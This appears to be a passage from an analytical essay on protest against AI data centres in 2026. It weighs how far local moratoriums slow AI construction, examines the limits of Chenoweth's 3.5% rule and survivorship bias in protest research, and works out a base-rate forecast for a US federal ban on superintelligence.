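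The other reason is that protesters can win. A council can reject a project within weeks, and 300 residents are a large share of the voters in a council election. Towns also learn what to do from each earlier victory. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* report describes a shared "opposition playbook" that communities have learned.

Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) suggests that these land disputes express a wider anxiety about what AI will do to jobs and daily life. If so, AI safety groups could recruit many of the protesters. But in FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026), an Ohio professor whose university polled residents on data centres said the main concerns were electricity bills and the power grid. A company that paid for its own power lines could satisfy many opponents.

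#### Whether it restrains AI

So far, the campaign has done little to slow AI development. Local governments passed 173 moratoriums on data centres in June 2026, compared with 8 in June 2025, yet *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (Davis and Olson, 2026) describes construction as continuing at "a blistering pace". The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that only 1.5 of the roughly 20 gigawatts of capacity planned in places with local restrictions faced delay. Most of the other projects had legal protection or didn't need the affected permit until after the pause ended. The delayed capacity is about 3% of the 50 gigawatts the firm expects the world to add in 2027.

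The effect could be larger from 2028. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) forecasts that the United States will add 62 gigawatts that year, most of it not yet under construction and nearly 30% in Texas. Texas stopped issuing some of the necessary permits in September. Its governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, wants a pause until the legislature passes new rules, which could make the freeze last eight months to a year. The morning after the election, senior leaders at OpenAI discussed whether to lower their expectations for computing capacity in 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *The Election Day Revolt That Threatens America's AI Boom*.

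Companies can also build elsewhere. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* notes that Google has announced a $15 billion expansion in Malaysia. The Center for AI Safety warns that better algorithms can make AI more capable without new data centres, so dangerous systems could arrive before a shortage of computing power slows anyone down. Campaigners who want to prevent superintelligence should therefore count a blocked data centre as a small delay at most.

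Some of the local victories may not last. Hill County in Texas withdrew a one-year ban after a developer sued. According to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*, state law often protects projects that already have approval, and restrictions make existing data centres more valuable. The biggest companies already own many of these centres, so they could benefit. In Ohio, a trade association official told WVXU that the industry hopes to work with towns to remove their bans (*Ohio's midterm elections pushed back on data centers*, 2026).

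### The 3.5% rule

Campaigners often say that no movement has failed once 3.5% of the population took part. The political scientist Erica Chenoweth popularised this claim in a 2013 talk. It came from Chenoweth's research with Maria Stephan on 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Of the nonviolent campaigns, 53% succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones.

Every campaign in the data aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupying army or create a new state. Chenoweth measured peak participation, usually at the largest single event, as a share of the population. 3.5% of the population is about 2.4 million people in Britain and about 12 million in the United States. PauseAI's biggest march in London had at most about 1,000 people.

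In a 2020 update, Chenoweth identified two campaigns that passed the 3.5% threshold but failed, in Brunei in 1962 and in Bahrain from 2011. Of the 18 campaigns that had passed it, 16 won. With so few cases, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 65% to 99%. Many campaigns also won with far fewer people, so 3.5% isn't a requirement, and Chenoweth cautions against treating it as a law. Chenoweth has also found that nonviolent campaigns succeeded less often after 2010, about a third of the time.

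The rule doesn't apply well to AI regulation. A dictatorship can collapse when soldiers refuse to shoot and officials stop coming to work, and a huge crowd makes both more likely. In a democracy, lawmakers decide whether a bill passes, and they can ignore a large march if they expect the marchers to vote the same way as before. About a million people, or 1.7% of the population, marched in London against the Iraq war in February 2003, and Britain joined the invasion a month later.

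Cause and effect may also run in both directions. People are more willing to join a revolt when the government already looks weak, so some campaigns may have passed 3.5% because they were about to win. An AI campaign that brought 12 million Americans onto the streets would get attention, but Chenoweth's data can't show how Congress would respond.

### What experts think, and the problem with famous winners

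Social Change Lab asked 120 academics who study protest what makes movements succeed. They rated the strategic use of nonviolent disruption as the most important tactical factor. About seven in ten thought disruption worked for causes that already had wide awareness and support, but far fewer thought it worked for unpopular ones. Harrison notes that "strategic" partly implies success, because few people would call a protest that backfired strategic. The survey also doesn't show how often campaigns win.

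The lab has also reviewed published studies. In a discussion of *Protest movements how effective are they*, its researchers argued that if protest had no effect, five out of five studies would almost never find a positive effect by chance. They multiplied five 5% chances together and gave the result as 0.0003%, but the correct figure is 0.00003%. The calculation also assumes that no other studies exist. If researchers ran 100 studies of something with no effect and published only the positive results, about five would appear in print, and all of them would show a positive effect. The lab's researchers gave the least weight to their own polling before and after British protests, which a critic thought was vulnerable to people saying what the interviewer wanted to hear.

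Studying famous campaigns creates a similar bias. Suppose 1,000 campaigns each release a film, and 50 of them eventually win (these numbers are invented).

| | Won | Lost | Share that won |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film went viral | 25 | 380 | 6% |
| Film did not go viral | 25 | 570 | 4% |

Of the campaigns with a viral film, 94% lost. A researcher who studied only the winners would find that half of them had a viral film, and might conclude that virality was a key to success. Most of those losing campaigns would be hard to find later, because few people write histories of campaigns that achieved nothing. Government petition sites are an exception because they also record the failures.

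The four campaigns in this section were chosen because they won, so they can't show how often campaigns win. Many of the cases in *Efficacy of AI Activism* (Harrison, 2023) have the same problem, because Harrison looked for past decisions to hold back a technology. He put the influence of protest at 1–15% for Sweden's decision not to build nuclear weapons and 40–70% for specific British climate policies in 2019. He spent only two to four hours on each case, so these ranges are informed guesses. Even exact figures would only show how much protest contributed to victories, and a campaign deciding what to do next also needs to know how often protest fails.

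### A forecast for a ban on superintelligence

A base rate is how often something has happened in similar past cases, which together form a reference class. It gives a forecaster a starting point that doesn't depend on how exciting the latest news is. For example, a forecaster might estimate the chance that campaigners' demand for a US federal law banning the development of superintelligence will be met before the new Congress ends in January 2029. The starting point for that estimate depends heavily on which past cases count as similar.

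| Reference class | Success rate | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All bills introduced in Congress | About 2% become law | Most have no campaign behind them, and some pass as part of other bills |
| State bills on data centres in 2025 | 40 of over 200, or just under 20% | Many probably asked for much less than a ban |
| States that considered a moratorium on data centres | 1 of 16 passed a bill through its legislature, or 6% | Very few cases, and passing a legislature isn't the same as becoming law |
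| Policy changes that 80% of Americans supported in polls | About 43% within four years | Pollsters mostly ask about proposals that are already prominent |

The information on state bills comes from Axios' *Local opposition creates roadblocks for AI boom* (2026). The information on moratoriums comes from a JPMorgan strategist quoted in Asianet Newsable's *The AI Buildout Has A New Problem, And It's Not Nvidia*. The last row comes from research by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page.

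The moratoriums are probably the best match, because they also have considerable public support and would halt a profitable activity connected with AI. One success in 16 gives a starting estimate of 6%, but the true rate could be from well under 1% to about 30%.

President Trump is another obstacle to a federal ban, because he has opposed strict limits on AI and will be in office for the whole period. If we assume a 25% chance that he would sign a ban passed by Congress or that Congress would override his veto, the estimate falls from 6% to 1.5%.

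A major AI disaster could change this. Suppose there is a 10% chance of one before 2029, and that it would raise the chance of a ban to 15%:

*(0.9 × 1.5%) + (0.1 × 15%) = about 3%*

The two figures for a disaster and the one for Trump's signature are judgements on which reasonable people could differ, so a range of 1% to 8% would reflect the uncertainty better than the single number. About half of the 3% comes from the disaster scenario, which fits PauseAI's view that a movement may have to wait for a shock. The forecast should rise if a ban gains several Republican sponsors or gets through a committee, since most failed bills never get that far, but it should change much less if another post gets 175 million views.
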